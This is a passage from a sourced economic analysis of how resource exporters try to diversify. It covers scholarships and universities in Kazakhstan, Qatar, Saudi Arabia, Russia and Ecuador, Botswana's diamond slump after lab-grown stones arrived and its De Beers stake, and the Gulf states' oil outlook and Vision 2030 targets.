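| Average, 1981–2014 | Correlation with resource share of exports | Correlation with rent per head |
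|---|---|---|
| University enrolment | −0.37 | 0.02 |
| Research spending as a share of GDP | −0.52 | 0.01 |
| Patent applications per head | −0.43 | 0.15 |
| Human development index | −0.09 | 0.57 |
| Public infrastructure per head | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Resource dependence goes with weaker universities and research, while high resource rent per head goes with better infrastructure and a higher human development index. That index combines schooling, life expectancy and income, so oil income raises it directly. On a narrower index of human capital, the link with rent per head was positive but not statistically significant. Rich oil states found it easier to buy roads and power stations than to build up research. Countries where resources supplied more than 85% of exports had about three and a half times as much infrastructure per person as those where the share was 25–50%. But they spent 0.26%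 of GDP on research, compared with 0.67%, and filed about a quarter as many patent applications per person.

Weak research may be a cause of oil dependence as well as a result, because a country with few skilled firms exports little besides its oil. These correlations therefore do not show that oil money weakens research.

Not all of the countries that diversified fastest had strong universities. Chile, Malaysia and Norway did better than similar countries on most measures, but Indonesia spent only 0.09% of GDP on research and Laos 0.04%, and they ranked just behind Oman for manufacturing growth. Lashitew and colleagues suggest that imported technology or state-owned companies can expand manufacturing without strong universities or much research spending. They linked education and innovation to growth in services but not in manufacturing, so universities seem more useful for building service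 industries than for a country's first factories.

### Kazakhstan's scholarships

Kazakhstan, which exports oil and metals, founded the Bolashak ("future") scholarship in 1993 to send students to leading foreign universities. It has had 12,731 graduates, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan's Bolashak Scholarship Sends Over 12,000 Students Abroad in 30 Years*. A master's degree now costs the state about $21,000–31,000 and a doctorate up to about $52,000. Even at $52,000 per graduate, the total would be about $660 million, although some early scholarships paid for longer bachelor's degrees and may have cost more.

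Graduates must return and work in Kazakhstan for up to five years. Only 235 people, or 1.9%, have lost their scholarships for staying away, but this excludes people who leave after completing their service. *Kazakhstan's Human Capital Problem* (2026), an opinion article in The Times of Central Asia, quotes some of these graduates and notes that comprehensive data on retention are unavailable. About 43% of graduates work in the private sector and 47% for the government or state-linked companies.

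The best evidence on what happens after graduates return is *Employment of international education graduates* (Jonbekova, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with 45 people with master's degrees in science or engineering. Of these, 32 had held Bolashak scholarships and 13 had studied at Nazarbayev University, a well-funded state university in the capital that teaches in English. A foreign degree helped people find work and win promotion, especially in oil companies and foreign firms.

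Graduates in fields without a local industry had a harder time. One had gone abroad to study nanotechnology when there was talk of building factories in Kazakhstan, and came home to find them already closed. The only work left in the field was university research. A specialist in space technology took four years to find a job close to the subject. Jonbekova and colleagues conclude that Kazakhstan lacked opportunities more than it lacked qualified people.

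The scholarship's rules made this worse. More than half of the 32 Bolashak graduates had gone back to their previous employer or to teach at a Kazakh university, often because their contract required it. An engineering geologist in the civil service complained that the job required a lawyer. Several graduates said public institutions paid less than their student grant had.

The interviews probably understate the programme's losses, because Jonbekova and colleagues interviewed only people who lived in Kazakhstan and had full-time jobs. But these people had graduated between 2015 and 2017, when cheap oil had stopped much of the country's hiring, so other years may have been easier for graduates.

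Officials running a scholarship programme also have to decide whether students choose their own subjects. One interviewee said that many Bolashak students chose oil and gas, then found there were more graduates than jobs. Officials could instead assign students to the industries they plan to build, but if the plan fails, those students could end up like the nanotechnology graduate. In 2022 Aigul Zhumabayeva, a former member of parliament, questioned the programme's effectiveness because Kazakhstan still hired foreign specialists for key posts 29 years after it began.

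### Qatar's foreign campuses and public jobs

Qatar invited American universities such as Cornell and Georgetown to open branches in Education City, which the state-backed Qatar Foundation built on the edge of Doha. It officially opened in 2003. Education City is meant to help turn Qatar into a "modern, knowledge-based economy by 2030", and MEED's *Education City* puts the development's value at $7.5 billion.

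The foundation also pays the running costs. *Hosting US branch campuses 'costs Qatar £280 million annually'* (Havergal, 2016) reported a Washington Post estimate of $404.8 million a year for six American campuses, excluding construction. The newspaper took Texas A&M University's share, $76.2 million, from a disclosed contract and estimated the rest from public records. Some of this money stays in Qatar. Carnegie Mellon University told Axios (*CMU leads in Trump's new foreign funding data*, 2026) that it spends more than 90% of its Qatari funds on running the Doha campus.

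Education City's class of 2026, its largest so far, had 1,100 graduates, of whom 444 were Qatari, according to Gulf Times' *Education system building the nation and shaping the future*. Dividing the 2014 running costs by all 1,100 graduates gives about $370,000 each. This figure is rough because costs have changed since 2014 and the cost estimate left out two institutions whose graduates are counted in the 2026 class. Even so, one year of Education City appears to have cost more than half as much as thirty years of Bolashak scholarships.

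Qatar Foundation says that eight in ten of its more than 12,000 alumni have jobs, according to Saleem (2026) in *Qatar Foundation graduates join workforce as skilled leaders and innovators*. That figure does not show whether they work in new industries or in ministries. Official survey data in *Qatar*, published by GLMM, a research programme on Gulf labour markets, show that about 70% of economically active Qataris worked in government departments in 2024 and 8% in private firms. If this year's 444 Qatari graduates followed the same pattern, about 36 would join private firms.

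That share has not grown. The private sector employed 10,320 Qataris in 2018, according to Oxford Business Group's *Matching sets*, and 10,223 in 2024. Foreigners held more than 99% of private-sector jobs. Brookings (2016) interviewed students and recent graduates in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates about their careers and argued that governments often try to reduce public employment without considering what young people want. Financial, social and cultural pressures influence their choices, so a better engineering degree may change little by itself.

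Few Qataris study engineering or science. Of the 3,938 who graduated at home or abroad in 2018, 668 had studied business, economics or finance, 250 engineering, 41 science or technology, and one mathematics.

Foreign graduates could supply some of the missing skills, and MEED's *Steady evolution at Education City* notes that Qatar's plan to diversify depends on persuading graduates to stay. Universities can also leave. The Texas Tribune's *Texas A&M University to close Qatar campus* (2024) reports that the university's board voted 7–1 in February 2024 to end a contract that ran to 2033. The university had begun to reconsider its presence because of instability in the Middle East. Its campus, which trains chemical, electrical, mechanical and petroleum engineers, will close by 2028. University College London had already left in 2020.

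### Counting start-ups in Saudi Arabia and Russia

Saudi Arabia opened the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a graduate research university on the Red Sea, in 2009. Saudi Vision 2030's online profile *KAUST* puts the university's founding endowment at about $20 billion. A 3% return on that sum would provide $600 million a year. In December 2025 the university had 184 faculty members and 1,851 students, 35% of them Saudi, according to a KAUST fact sheet (2025). With about 650 Saudi students, KAUST can affect the national workforce only if its research leads to new companies.

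KAUST has produced research. Its *Our Impact* page lists 1,077 patents, 524 of them American. The four companies listed there under joint publications with industry are the oil company Saudi Aramco, the chemical maker SABIC, and the national electricity and desalination companies. The state controls all four, and the two largest depend on oil and gas.

KAUST's figures for start-ups are harder to interpret. Its accelerator programme has supported 374, according to the fact sheet. But KAUST's *2019 Annual Report* (2021) describes its start-up support as open to all entrepreneurs in Saudi Arabia, so many of these firms may have no connection with the university's laboratories. The fact sheet says they have raised $648 million, while the university has also announced a total of more than $1 billion. Both figures measure money raised from investors, not income from customers. Some of that money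 may come from the state, since KAUST itself invests in start-ups and in 2022 was setting up a fund of about $200 million, according to Arab News' *KAUST spends $200m to promote tech startups in Saudi Arabia* (2022).

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *KAUST Startups Top $1 Billion, Signaling Saudi Arabia's Deep-Tech Breakout* names two of the companies that have expanded abroad. Rimrubber sells and fits tyres in four Gulf countries, and iStoria helps people learn English. Both export services, but neither obviously needed a $20 billion research university. Intelmatix, which sells artificial intelligence software to companies, is closer to the original idea. A KAUST graduate co-founded it, and it has raised $20 million.

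Russia's government tried to create a district for such companies at Skolkovo, outside Moscow. President Dmitry Medvedev announced the project in 2010 as a way to reduce the country's reliance on energy exports. Companies that the Skolkovo Foundation accepts as residents receive tax breaks and can apply for grants.

The foundation was supposed to fund itself largely from its own income. Russia's Accounts Chamber, the state audit office, found that it received 58.6 billion rubles from the federal budget in 2013–2015. Subsidies made up almost 78% of its income and its own operations only 4.5%, according to *Black holes of Russian economy* (2017), a blog post that draws on reporting by the news outlet RBC. Interest on budget money that the foundation had left in the bank made up almost 7% more.

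Prosecutors had already criticised how the Skolkovo Foundation awarded grants. They said it gave 3.6 billion rubles to 17 projects without checking whether they were viable, and that members of the grant committee had an interest in three of the projects. One of those members was the foundation's president, Viktor Vekselberg (East-West Digital News, *Skolkovo misused $1 billion, Viktor Vekselberg personally cited in prosecutor's report*). The foundation replied that it had corrected some violations and was tightening its controls (The Moscow Times, 2013).

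Skolkovo's later results look much better. At the end of 2022, its 3,500 resident companies had 79,000 jobs and yearly revenue of 351.9 billion rubles, according to AK&M's *By the end of 2022, the Skolkovo Foundation has achieved its KPIs* (2023). The foundation's preliminary revenue figure for 2024 was more than 700 billion rubles. If even a small part of this business exists because of Skolkovo, the subsidies may have been worthwhile.

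But a tax break attracts companies that would have existed anyway, and the total counts all their sales. Much of the growth since 2022 probably came from inflation and from Russian customers who lost their Western suppliers after the invasion of Ukraine. Sales to these customers help Russian programmers, but they replace imports without earning much foreign currency. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Skolkovo's main academic partner, had helped found its university but withdrew in February 2022 because of the war.

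### Yachay, a project of one president

Ecuador, an oil exporter, combined a university with a planned "City of Knowledge" for technology companies in a project called Yachay, the Kichwa word for knowledge. President Rafael Correa apparently thought of the city after an official visit to South Korea, according to Salazar-Medina (2024), in *La universidad de investigación de tecnología experimental Yachay*. The government expropriated 4,462 hectares of farmland in northern Ecuador, more than seven times the area of Songdo, the Korean business district that inspired the project. Correa called Yachay the most important project in Ecuador's history. The university opened in March 2014, a few months before the oil price began to fall.

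In 2015 Yachay received $20 million for 425 undergraduates, or about $47,000 each, while the Central University in Quito received about $3,400 for each of its 37,000 students. Spending per student is high at a new university that has yet to fill its places. But even spread over the 1,500 students Yachay had by 2023, the same budget would come to about $13,000 each, almost four times the Central University's figure.

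Three of the four people who governed the university lived in California, where they were professors, and met the fourth by video call. Each earned about $18,000 a month, when Ecuador's minimum wage was $340, though they later cut their pay by a tenth. Fernando Albericio, the first rector and the only one of the four to live on campus, complained publicly about these arrangements after leaving in 2015. A state audit then examined most of his complaints, according to La Historia, a news site.

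By March 2023 the university had had ten rectors in nine years, each of whom brought in new staff. It had no permanent professors until 2022. A member of the commission that the higher education authorities appointed to take it over told Salazar-Medina that the university had never managed to draw up an innovation plan and lacked the tools to prepare a patent. The state company in charge of the city worked so separately from the university that the student president learned of the company's projects only when it was closing.

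Correa left office in 2017. In January 2023 President Guillermo Lasso closed the City of Knowledge and the state company, citing excessive running costs (Primicias, *Ejecutivo ordena el cierre de la Ciudad del Conocimiento Yachay*, 2023). The university survived partly because parliament had founded it under a separate law.

Salazar-Medina contrasts Yachay with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of its models. South Korea set up KAIST in the early 1970s as a graduate school, so it could recruit from existing universities. Yachay started with first-year students and largely bypassed Ecuador's other universities. Korean steel, shipbuilding and electronics companies were also growing quickly when KAIST's first engineers graduated, while Ecuador had no comparable industries.

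Losing a patron does not always end such a project. KAUST survived the death of King Abdullah in 2015, and its endowment protected it from yearly budget decisions. Skolkovo kept its subsidies after Medvedev left the presidency in 2012. Qatar's emir abdicated in 2013 in favour of his son, who continued to fund Education City. Yachay had neither an endowment nor a friendly successor, and it had to compete for money during an oil slump.

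### Evidence that could justify waiting

Defenders say it is too early to judge. Most of Education City's alumni are still under 45, and Chile's salmon industry took about twenty years to develop. Skills remain useful when a resource loses its value, provided the people who have them stay. There are also benefits besides exports. Bolashak graduates include 470 practising doctors, and *How international higher education graduates contribute to their home country*, a study of Kazakhstan's scholarship holders, finds that they help to develop local talent. But that study relies on perceived contributions, and people are likely to view their own work favourably.

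The defenders' argument is reasonable, but without a deadline and a test, a government could use it to defend any campus indefinitely. The most useful test for a scholarship would compare people who narrowly won one with people who narrowly missed it, and follow both groups, including those who emigrate, for fifteen years or more. A technology park could do the same with companies it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected. That comparison should measure sales abroad, excluding sales to oil companies, and continue after the tax breaks end. Some of the data exist. Ptitsyn and Efimov, in *Measuring innovative performance of Skolkovo companies*, used international sales as one of their indicators for 137 firms.

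Oil still earns roughly half of Kazakhstan's export income, but this is a poor measure of the effect of Bolashak's 12,731 graduates, who are only about one in 700 of the country's workers. National export figures are more useful for the small Gulf states, where one campus can train a noticeable share of the citizens. Fattouh and Shahabi (2019), in *The Gulf economies' long road towards better diversification*, found that Gulf oil exporters still scored below many emerging economies, including other commodity exporters, on most measures of how varied and sophisticated an economy is.

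These programmes also take time, which limits what they can do about a technological shock. Qatar set up its foundation in 1995 and opened Education City eight years later. A government that starts building at the first warning could lose its resource income before its first graduates are old enough to run companies. Scholarships are quicker, since a master's student can be home within two years, but returning graduates still need employers.

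## Botswana and lab-grown diamonds

Botswana is a good test of whether long warning and good government are enough to make a state diversify. It educated its citizens, saved part of its diamond rent abroad and held regular elections, and for decades its planners expected the diamonds to run out. Geologists found diamonds there in 1967, a year after independence, when Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world. The Institute for Security Studies' *Turning diamonds into development* attributes the country's rise to upper-middle-income status to independent courts, secure property rights and open budgeting.

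Diamonds have historically made up at least 70% of Botswana's exports, about a third of government revenue and a quarter of GDP, according to allAfrica's (2026) summary of an analysis by the journalist Peter Fabricius. Most of them come from Debswana, a mining company that the government and De Beers own in equal shares. De Beers also sells most of Debswana's stones. The government owns 15% of De Beers, and the mining group Anglo American owns the other 85%.

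### How Botswana spent its savings

In 1994 Botswana set up the Pula Fund to invest surplus diamond income abroad. Unlike Norway's fund, it had no binding rule for deposits or withdrawals. The government followed a budgeting principle that mineral revenue should pay for investment while other revenue covered day-to-day costs. But it counted much of its spending on schools and clinics as investment, so it could keep to the principle without saving anything abroad.

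The IMF's *Botswana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) shows that the government's financial assets exceeded its debts by 71% of GDP in 2001, but by the 2024/25 financial year its debts exceeded its financial assets by 30% of GDP. Its deposits at the central bank, which include its share of the Pula Fund, had shrunk to 3.1% of GDP. The IMF blames the decline on the 2008 financial crisis, a weak diamond market in 2014 and the pandemic, but also on spending that never fully adjusted to a long fall in mineral revenue.

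Even if Botswana had left its fund untouched, the returns could not have replaced diamond revenue. A 3% return on a fund worth 71% of GDP is about 2% of GDP a year, whereas mineral revenue was 13.3% of GDP as recently as 2022/23. But spending down the fund could have covered a deficit of 7% of GDP for ten years, about as long as a new export industry needs to get started.

### Programmes that sold mostly at home

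Botswana began subsidising other industries long before lab-grown diamonds mattered. From 1982 its Financial Assistance Policy gave new firms cash grants and paid part of their workers' wages for five years. Many closed when the money stopped, and some had claimed money for jobs that did not exist. The government ended the scheme in 2001 and offered subsidised loans instead. From 2010 an Economic Diversification Drive favoured local suppliers in government purchasing, but diamond revenue partly funded that purchasing.

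One factory did export. From 1993 it assembled Hyundai cars in Gaborone, the capital, for South Africa, which belongs to the same customs union. For a few years in the late 1990s cars were Botswana's second-largest export. South African carmakers complained that the plant did little more than finish nearly complete vehicles, and the business collapsed in 2000. Its exports depended on duty-free access to one neighbour, and few local suppliers had developed around it.

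The government had more success in keeping diamond work in the country. De Beers moved its main sales of rough stones from London to Gaborone in 2013, and cutting factories opened there. Like mining, these jobs depended on diamonds. Motseta and Mutsaka (2025), in *Lab-grown diamonds are crushing this African economy*, interviewed Keorapetse Koko, who lost her job after cutting and polishing stones for 17 years. She told them, "The skills I learned are only relevant to the diamond industry."

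Botswana did grow outside mining. Ross and Werker found that it outperformed the typical resource-poor African country in manufacturing and services output, and its wildlife tourism earns foreign currency. But its exports barely diversified, and diamonds still made up about 80% of them from 2012 to 2023.

### How factories make diamonds

A lab-grown diamond has the same chemistry and crystal structure as a mined one, and nobody can tell them apart by eye. Manufacturers use two methods. In one, a press squeezes carbon and metal to more than 50,000 times atmospheric pressure at around 1,400°C. The carbon dissolves in the molten metal and crystallises on a small diamond seed. In the other, microwaves break up hydrogen and a carbon-rich gas, such as methane, in a low-pressure chamber. Carbon settles on thin slices of hot diamond, and the hydrogen strips away carbon that settles in other forms,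 such as graphite. A stone takes days or weeks to grow.

Anyone with the machines and cheap electricity can make lab-grown diamonds, so high profits attract new producers, mostly in China and India. General Electric made diamonds for industry in the 1950s and gem-quality stones in 1971, but the gems cost too much to sell as jewellery. The IMF says lab-grown gems entered the jewellery market around 2015, when producers grew less than a million carats of rough stones. It expected producers to grow 25 million carats in 2025, compared with 14.8 million carats of all qualities from Botswana's mines.

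Wholesale prices of lab-grown stones have fallen by 90% since 2019. A one-carat lab-grown diamond now sells in shops for about $800 and a natural one for $4,220. At three carats the prices are $3,735 and $55,255. The gap is wider because large natural stones are rare, while a factory can grow a bigger crystal.

Botswana had fairly little time to prepare for competition from lab-grown diamonds. If the first credible warning came in 2015, it had about eight years before demand for natural stones dropped in 2023. If the warning came in 2018, when De Beers itself began selling lab-grown jewellery under the name Lightbox, it had five. But the government had known for much longer that the mines would eventually run out, and new exports developed to replace them would have helped just as much when demand fell.

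### How much of the slump is due to lab-grown stones

The IMF lists lab-grown stones, weak demand in China and the United States, and competition from other luxuries as causes of the slump, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Jewellers and traders had also overstocked after a boom in 2021–22. Weak demand in China is largely a separate problem from lab-grown diamonds, since Americans buy more than three-quarters of the world's lab-grown stones.

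A reasonable guess is that lab-grown stones have caused a lasting loss of around a fifth of natural diamond sales, in addition to the losses from the Chinese slump and overstocking. Lab-grown stones made up over a fifth of world diamond jewellery sales in 2024, so of every $100 spent, about $20 went on them and $80 on natural stones. If those buyers would otherwise have spent the same money on smaller natural diamonds, natural sales were a fifth lower than they would have been. If they would have bought natural stones of the same size, the $20 replaced about $105 of natural sales, a loss of more than half, which is implausible. Some buyers would have bought no diamond at all, which lowers the estimate.

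Events in 2026 also point to a lasting loss. In an ordinary recovery, prices rise with output. But Mckay (2026) reports in *Consortium moves to finalise De Beers acquisition from Anglo American* that De Beers received an average of $105 a carat in the first half of the year, down 32%. Part of the drop may reflect a cheaper mix of stones.

### From slump to rebound

Debswana's sales fell by 46% in 2024, according to The Common Sense's *IMF Cautions Botswana*. The table shows how the state's finances changed, based on IMF figures. All figures except diamond output are percentages of GDP for financial years that begin in April.

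| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond output, million carats | 24.5 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 14.8 |
| Mineral revenue | 13.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Customs union revenue | 5.4 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Government spending | 29.1 | 32.4 | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| Budget deficit | 0.0 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| Government debt minus assets | 15.5 | 19.2 | 30.0 | 38.0 |

Mineral revenue fell by more than 11 percentage points of GDP in two years, but total revenue fell by only 3. Most of the difference was made up by revenue from the customs union, which shares out duties collected largely on South Africa's imports. Botswana does not control that money, and the IMF expects it to shrink. More than half of the 2024 deficit came from higher spending, including pay.

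Output fell 2.8% in 2024 and a further 0.7% in 2025. In October 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence, and Duma Boko became president. The new government had promised higher wages and pensions, but soon had trouble paying its suppliers. In August 2025 shortages in clinics and hospitals led to a public health emergency.

In September 2025 Boko launched a new sovereign wealth fund. It is meant to put public money, possibly including mineral revenue, into investments that broaden the economy, whereas the Pula Fund was meant to save abroad. Motseta and Mutsaka found few details of the new fund's size or investors. Diamond World's *Botswana Pushes Economic Diversification After S&P Downgrade Highlights Diamond Dependence* reports that the rating agency S&P lowered Botswana's credit rating in September 2025 and again in March 2026, the second time because of the long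 diamond slump and pressure on the budget.

Then the mines restarted idle production lines, and GDP in the second quarter of 2026 was 8.7% higher than a year earlier. Lute (2026), in *Diamonds light the way again as economy roars back!*, points out that the comparison is with a very weak quarter. Diamond output had dropped by 43% in the second quarter of 2025, and it would have to rise by 75% from that level to recover fully. Real GDP also values diamonds at a fixed year's prices, so it overstates the recovery in income when diamonds are getting cheaper.

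The government now expects the economy to grow by 3.8% in 2026 (Masendu, 2026, *Botswana raises growth forecast as diamond market recovers*). That would only return output to its 2023 level, with a larger population. American sales of natural diamonds were up 5–6% this year, but the minerals minister, Bogolo Kenewendo, said it was too soon to know whether demand would last.

### The plan to own 30% of De Beers

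Anglo American put its 85% of De Beers up for sale in 2024. Botswana had a right of first refusal, and Boko at first wanted a majority. In 2025 the IMF advised against any increase in Botswana's stake because the state was short of money and the country already depended heavily on diamonds. Boko replied that December, "We said we want De Beers, and we are going to take it" (Mabuza 2025, *Botswana Reiterates Intent to Acquire Majority Stake in De Beers*).

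By October 2026 Botswana planned to hold about 25% of De Beers, according to MiningMX's *Botswana Nears Agreement to Increase De Beers Stake* (2026). On 9 November Boko told parliament that the country's existing stake would double to 30%, making Botswana the largest single shareholder. The main buyer would be the Global Diamond Consortium, led by Gareth Penny, a former head of De Beers. Angola's state diamond company expects to pay about $180 million for 10%, according to MiningMX's *Angola to pay $180m for 10% stake in De Beers* (2026). Namibia would also take a share.

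None of this is final. On the day of Boko's speech, Anglo American was still working towards binding documents, and Motseta (2026) reported in *Diamond-rich Botswana says it will increase its stake in De Beers* that the consortium had not completed the purchase. The parties had still not signed by late November. The division of shares is also unclear. If the consortium takes a majority, Botswana can be the largest shareholder only if the consortium's members are counted as separate shareholders.

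The case for buying into De Beers rests on influence and a low price. Botswana supplies about 70% of the company's rough diamonds, so an owner who neglected marketing or favoured other mines could do the country great harm. Advertising natural diamonds also benefits every producer, so each has an incentive to leave the cost to others. Governments that own the company together could share that cost and perhaps hold back supply when demand is weak.

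De Beers was worth $12.75 billion in 2011, according to Ncube's *De Beers Set to Sell for US$1 Billion* (2026). Angola's price implies a value of about $1.8 billion. At that price, another 15% would cost Botswana $270 million, or roughly 1.4% of GDP. It would cost less at the $1 billion for the whole business that Bloomberg's *Anglo said to be in talks to sell De Beers* (2026) reported in July. The cost objection is therefore weaker than when the IMF raised it. At that time, Anglo American valued De Beers at about $4.1 billion, and the additional 36% needed for a majority would have cost some $1.5 billion, more than two-fifths of Botswana's foreign reserves.

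The other objection is as strong as ever, because if lab-grown stones keep winning customers, the state will lose mineral revenue and its shares will lose value at the same time. allAfrica quotes an analyst who called the purchase "a gamble with the odds heavily stacked against Botswana". De Beers lost $113 million before interest, tax and depreciation in the first half of 2026, so its owners may have to put in more money. Its subsidiary Element Six makes synthetic diamonds for industry, which is a partial hedge, but De Beers has closed Lightbox.

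The extra shares would add little income. By the usual estimate, the state already collects about 80% of Debswana's profit through taxes, royalties and dividends. Doubling its stake in De Beers to 30% would give it another 15% of the remaining 20%, or three percentage points. According to Tlhage, in *Former Governor*, Keith Jefferis, an economist and former senior official at the central bank, suggested raising the stake to 26%, which would be enough to block major decisions. This seems the better bargain because it would buy most of the influence, while going from 26% to 30% would add risk without giving the state control.

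### Which explanation fits a well-governed democracy

Botswana is landlocked and has about 2.5 million people, and its firms compete with much larger South African ones inside the customs union. Geography raises costs but cannot fully explain the failure to diversify. Laos is also landlocked, yet it built up manufacturing quickly. Its neighbours were booming, however, while South Africa has had slow growth and high unemployment.

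Dutch disease partly fits Botswana's case. The IMF estimated that the pula was about 10% overvalued in 2024, and that labour costs outside the diamond sector had risen 22% relative to those of Botswana's trading partners since 2013. But unemployment was 27.6% in early 2024, so mines and shops were hardly competing with factories for scarce workers. The public payroll, at more than 13% of GDP, probably does more to keep pay expectations high. Manufacturing also shrank in 2024, when it should have had some relief if Dutch disease were the only cause. The managed exchange rate may have delayed that relief by adjusting slowly.

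Comfort is a more plausible political explanation for Botswana's failure to diversify than fear of rivals, the motive in Dunning's theory, which explains little in a country that gave grants to private business. For much of the twentieth century De Beers bought up surplus stones to keep prices steady, so Botswana's income swung less than an oil state's and its government had less reason to look for other sources of income. One party won every election for 58 years while diamonds paid for schools, clinics and public jobs, and no group of voters or firms had much to gain from a painful change.

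Botswana restrained corruption and theft better than most resource exporters, but it was less good at helping firms grow. In *Addressing growth bottlenecks in Botswana*, Gaafar, Meyer Cirkel and colleagues (2025) found that firms complained of poor access to finance, governance problems, insecure land rights and weak infrastructure. The state's own projects could also fail badly, as when it abandoned a half-built glass factory at Palapye.

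The design of Botswana's support programmes is the best-supported explanation for its failure to diversify. Officials paid firms for creating jobs or supplying the government but rarely made support conditional on exports, the weakness Cherif and Hasanov would predict. Steady diamond income let the programmes continue for decades without this condition. Botswana's record does not show whether stricter export conditions would have worked in such a small economy, because no government there tried them for long.

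### Whether the recovery weakens the will to change

Botswana has already delayed change once because it expected a rebound. The IMF (2024) still projected a strong recovery for 2025, and mining companies cut output only partly while unsold stones piled up. The economy shrank instead. Chile's nitrate producers similarly mistook their recovery in the mid-1920s for a return to normal.

Botswana did make some reforms during the downturn. In 2025 the government centralised its purchasing, let the pula fall faster and moved to tax foreign digital services. The central bank raised its main interest rate from 1.9% to 3.5%, and the rate stood at 5.5% by October 2026. Since the mines recovered, the government has announced the larger De Beers stake and a campaign to market Botswana's diamonds, but it has also announced a state company to explore for other minerals. In October the government and De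 Beers put an initial 1 billion pula (about $75 million) into a joint fund for diversification. Copper exports are also rising. This would make Botswana less exposed to lab-grown stones but leave it a mineral exporter, as Chile was after nitrate.

The IMF wants Botswana to save any mineral revenue above the forecast. Although the IMF expects a gradual recovery, it forecasts mineral revenue of only 5.6% of GDP in 2030, less than half the 2022/23 share. Without further cuts or new taxes, the deficit would still be 7% of GDP.

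## The Gulf states since 2014: new sectors, AI data centres and the 2026 war

Botswana's diamond income collapsed before it had developed other exports to replace it. The oil monarchies of the Gulf (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman) still have time to diversify, because world demand for oil has not yet begun a lasting fall. Most of them also have far more rent per head to invest than Botswana. Since the oil price slumped after mid-2014, they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on tourism, transport, factories and, most recently, data centres for artificial intelligence (AI).

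### How much oil the world may still buy

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly oil-importing governments, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. The report contains several scenarios, each showing what would follow from certain policies. The agency's director, Fatih Birol, stresses that none is a forecast, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026).

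Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief, how the scenarios differ. The Current Policies Scenario counts only policies already in force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds governments' firmly developed plans. A net-zero scenario works backwards from a 1.5°C limit on global warming. In earlier editions, oil demand in this scenario fell by about three-quarters by 2050. The 2026 outlook adds an Additional Response Case, in which governments react to this year's war in the Gulf by switching to electricity faster.

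Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little from 2025. In that year's Stated Policies Scenario, oil demand peaked at 102 million barrels a day around 2030 and then slowly declined (IEA, *Stepping up the pace of change?*). In the 2026 edition, demand in 2035 is just over 101 million barrels a day under stated policies and 97 million in the new case (The Jerusalem Post, *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%*, 2026).

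In the highest forecasts, oil demand does not peak. The IEA's *Expanding the world we know* describes a scenario in which electric car sales stall outside China and Europe, while poorer countries burn more oil on the roads and in aircraft. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) shows that OPEC, the exporters' cartel, expected even higher demand. OPEC raised its long-term forecast again in June, according to Argus Media's *Opec revises 2050 oil demand forecast higher* (2026).

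| World oil demand, million barrels a day | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| OPEC outlook (2025) | – | 123 |
| Current policies (IEA, 2025) | 105 | 113 |
| Stated policies (IEA, 2026) | just over 101 | – |
| Additional response (IEA, 2026) | 97 | 85 |

World oil demand was 100 million barrels a day in 2024, so even the Additional Response Case implies a drop of only 3% by 2035. But prices can fall much further than volumes. The oil price more than halved after mid-2014, while world demand was still growing and supply exceeded it by only about 2%.

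Gulf wells would probably be among the last to close, because they produce oil very cheaply. The Gulf states would mainly lose rent on each barrel, even if they sold as many barrels as before.

The Gulf states therefore have a fairly long lead time. It is between 15 and 25 years if the first credible warning came around 2015, when governments agreed the Paris climate accord and batteries were quickly getting cheaper, and the loss comes in the 2030s. That is at least as long as Chile had with nitrate. But the 2014 fall in oil prices, rather than a forecast, prompted most of their diversification programmes.

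### Vision 2030 against its own targets

Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince and effective ruler, launched Vision 2030 in April 2016. The plan set numerical targets, which makes it easier to judge than most diversification plans. The table compares six of the original targets with recent official figures.

| | Before the plan | 2024 or 2025 | Original 2030 target |
|---|---|---|---|
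| Non-oil state revenue, billion riyals | 163 | about 500 | 1,000 |
| Non-oil exports, % of non-oil GDP | 16 | about 25 | 50 |
| Private sector, % of GDP | 40 | about 47 | 65 |
| Unemployment among Saudis, % | 11.6 | about 7 | 7 |
| Women in the labour force, % | 22 | about 35 | 30 |
| Assets of the Public Investment Fund, billion riyals | 600 | about 3,400 | 7,000 |

Saudi Arabia did best where the state could act alone. The number of women in work rose quickly after the government ended the ban on women driving and relaxed other restrictions. Progress was slower where it depended on foreign customers choosing Saudi goods. Foreign direct investment has also been disappointing, at around $30 billion in 2024 against a target of $100 billion a year by 2030.

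The Saudi government prefers to cite state revenue as evidence of success. Non-oil revenue has tripled since the plan began and now covers 36% of state spending, up from 17%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Eyes $1 Trillion in Investment Opportunities as Non-Oil Revenues Triple* (2026). These figures imply that spending rose by about 40%. If spending had stayed the same, non-oil revenue would now cover about half of it. To reach the 2030 target, non-oil revenue would have to double within five years.

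Most of the increase came from taxes and fees. The Saudi government introduced a 5% value-added tax in 2018 and raised it to 15% in 2020, and it charges employers a fee for each foreign worker. Unlike the rulers of a pure rentier state, Saudi rulers now gain revenue when private business grows.

### How much non-oil activity depends on oil money

If the Saudi state uses oil revenue to pay a teacher 100 riyals, and the teacher spends 80 of them in shops, about 10 return to the state as value-added tax. The budget records those 10 riyals as non-oil revenue, although they depend on a salary paid from oil.

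Nobody publishes a figure for how much Saudi non-oil activity would continue if oil income collapsed. The closest test came in 2016, when the government cut spending and delayed payments to building firms. Non-oil output grew by only about 0.2% that year, and one of the largest contractors laid off tens of thousands of workers.

More recent data look better. In 2023 Saudi Arabia cut oil production to support the price, and non-oil output still grew by more than 4%. But the state kept spending that year and borrowed to cover a deficit, so this growth doesn't establish that the rest of the economy no longer moves with oil, as optimists conclude. Non-oil growth would also have to hold up when oil-funded spending fell.

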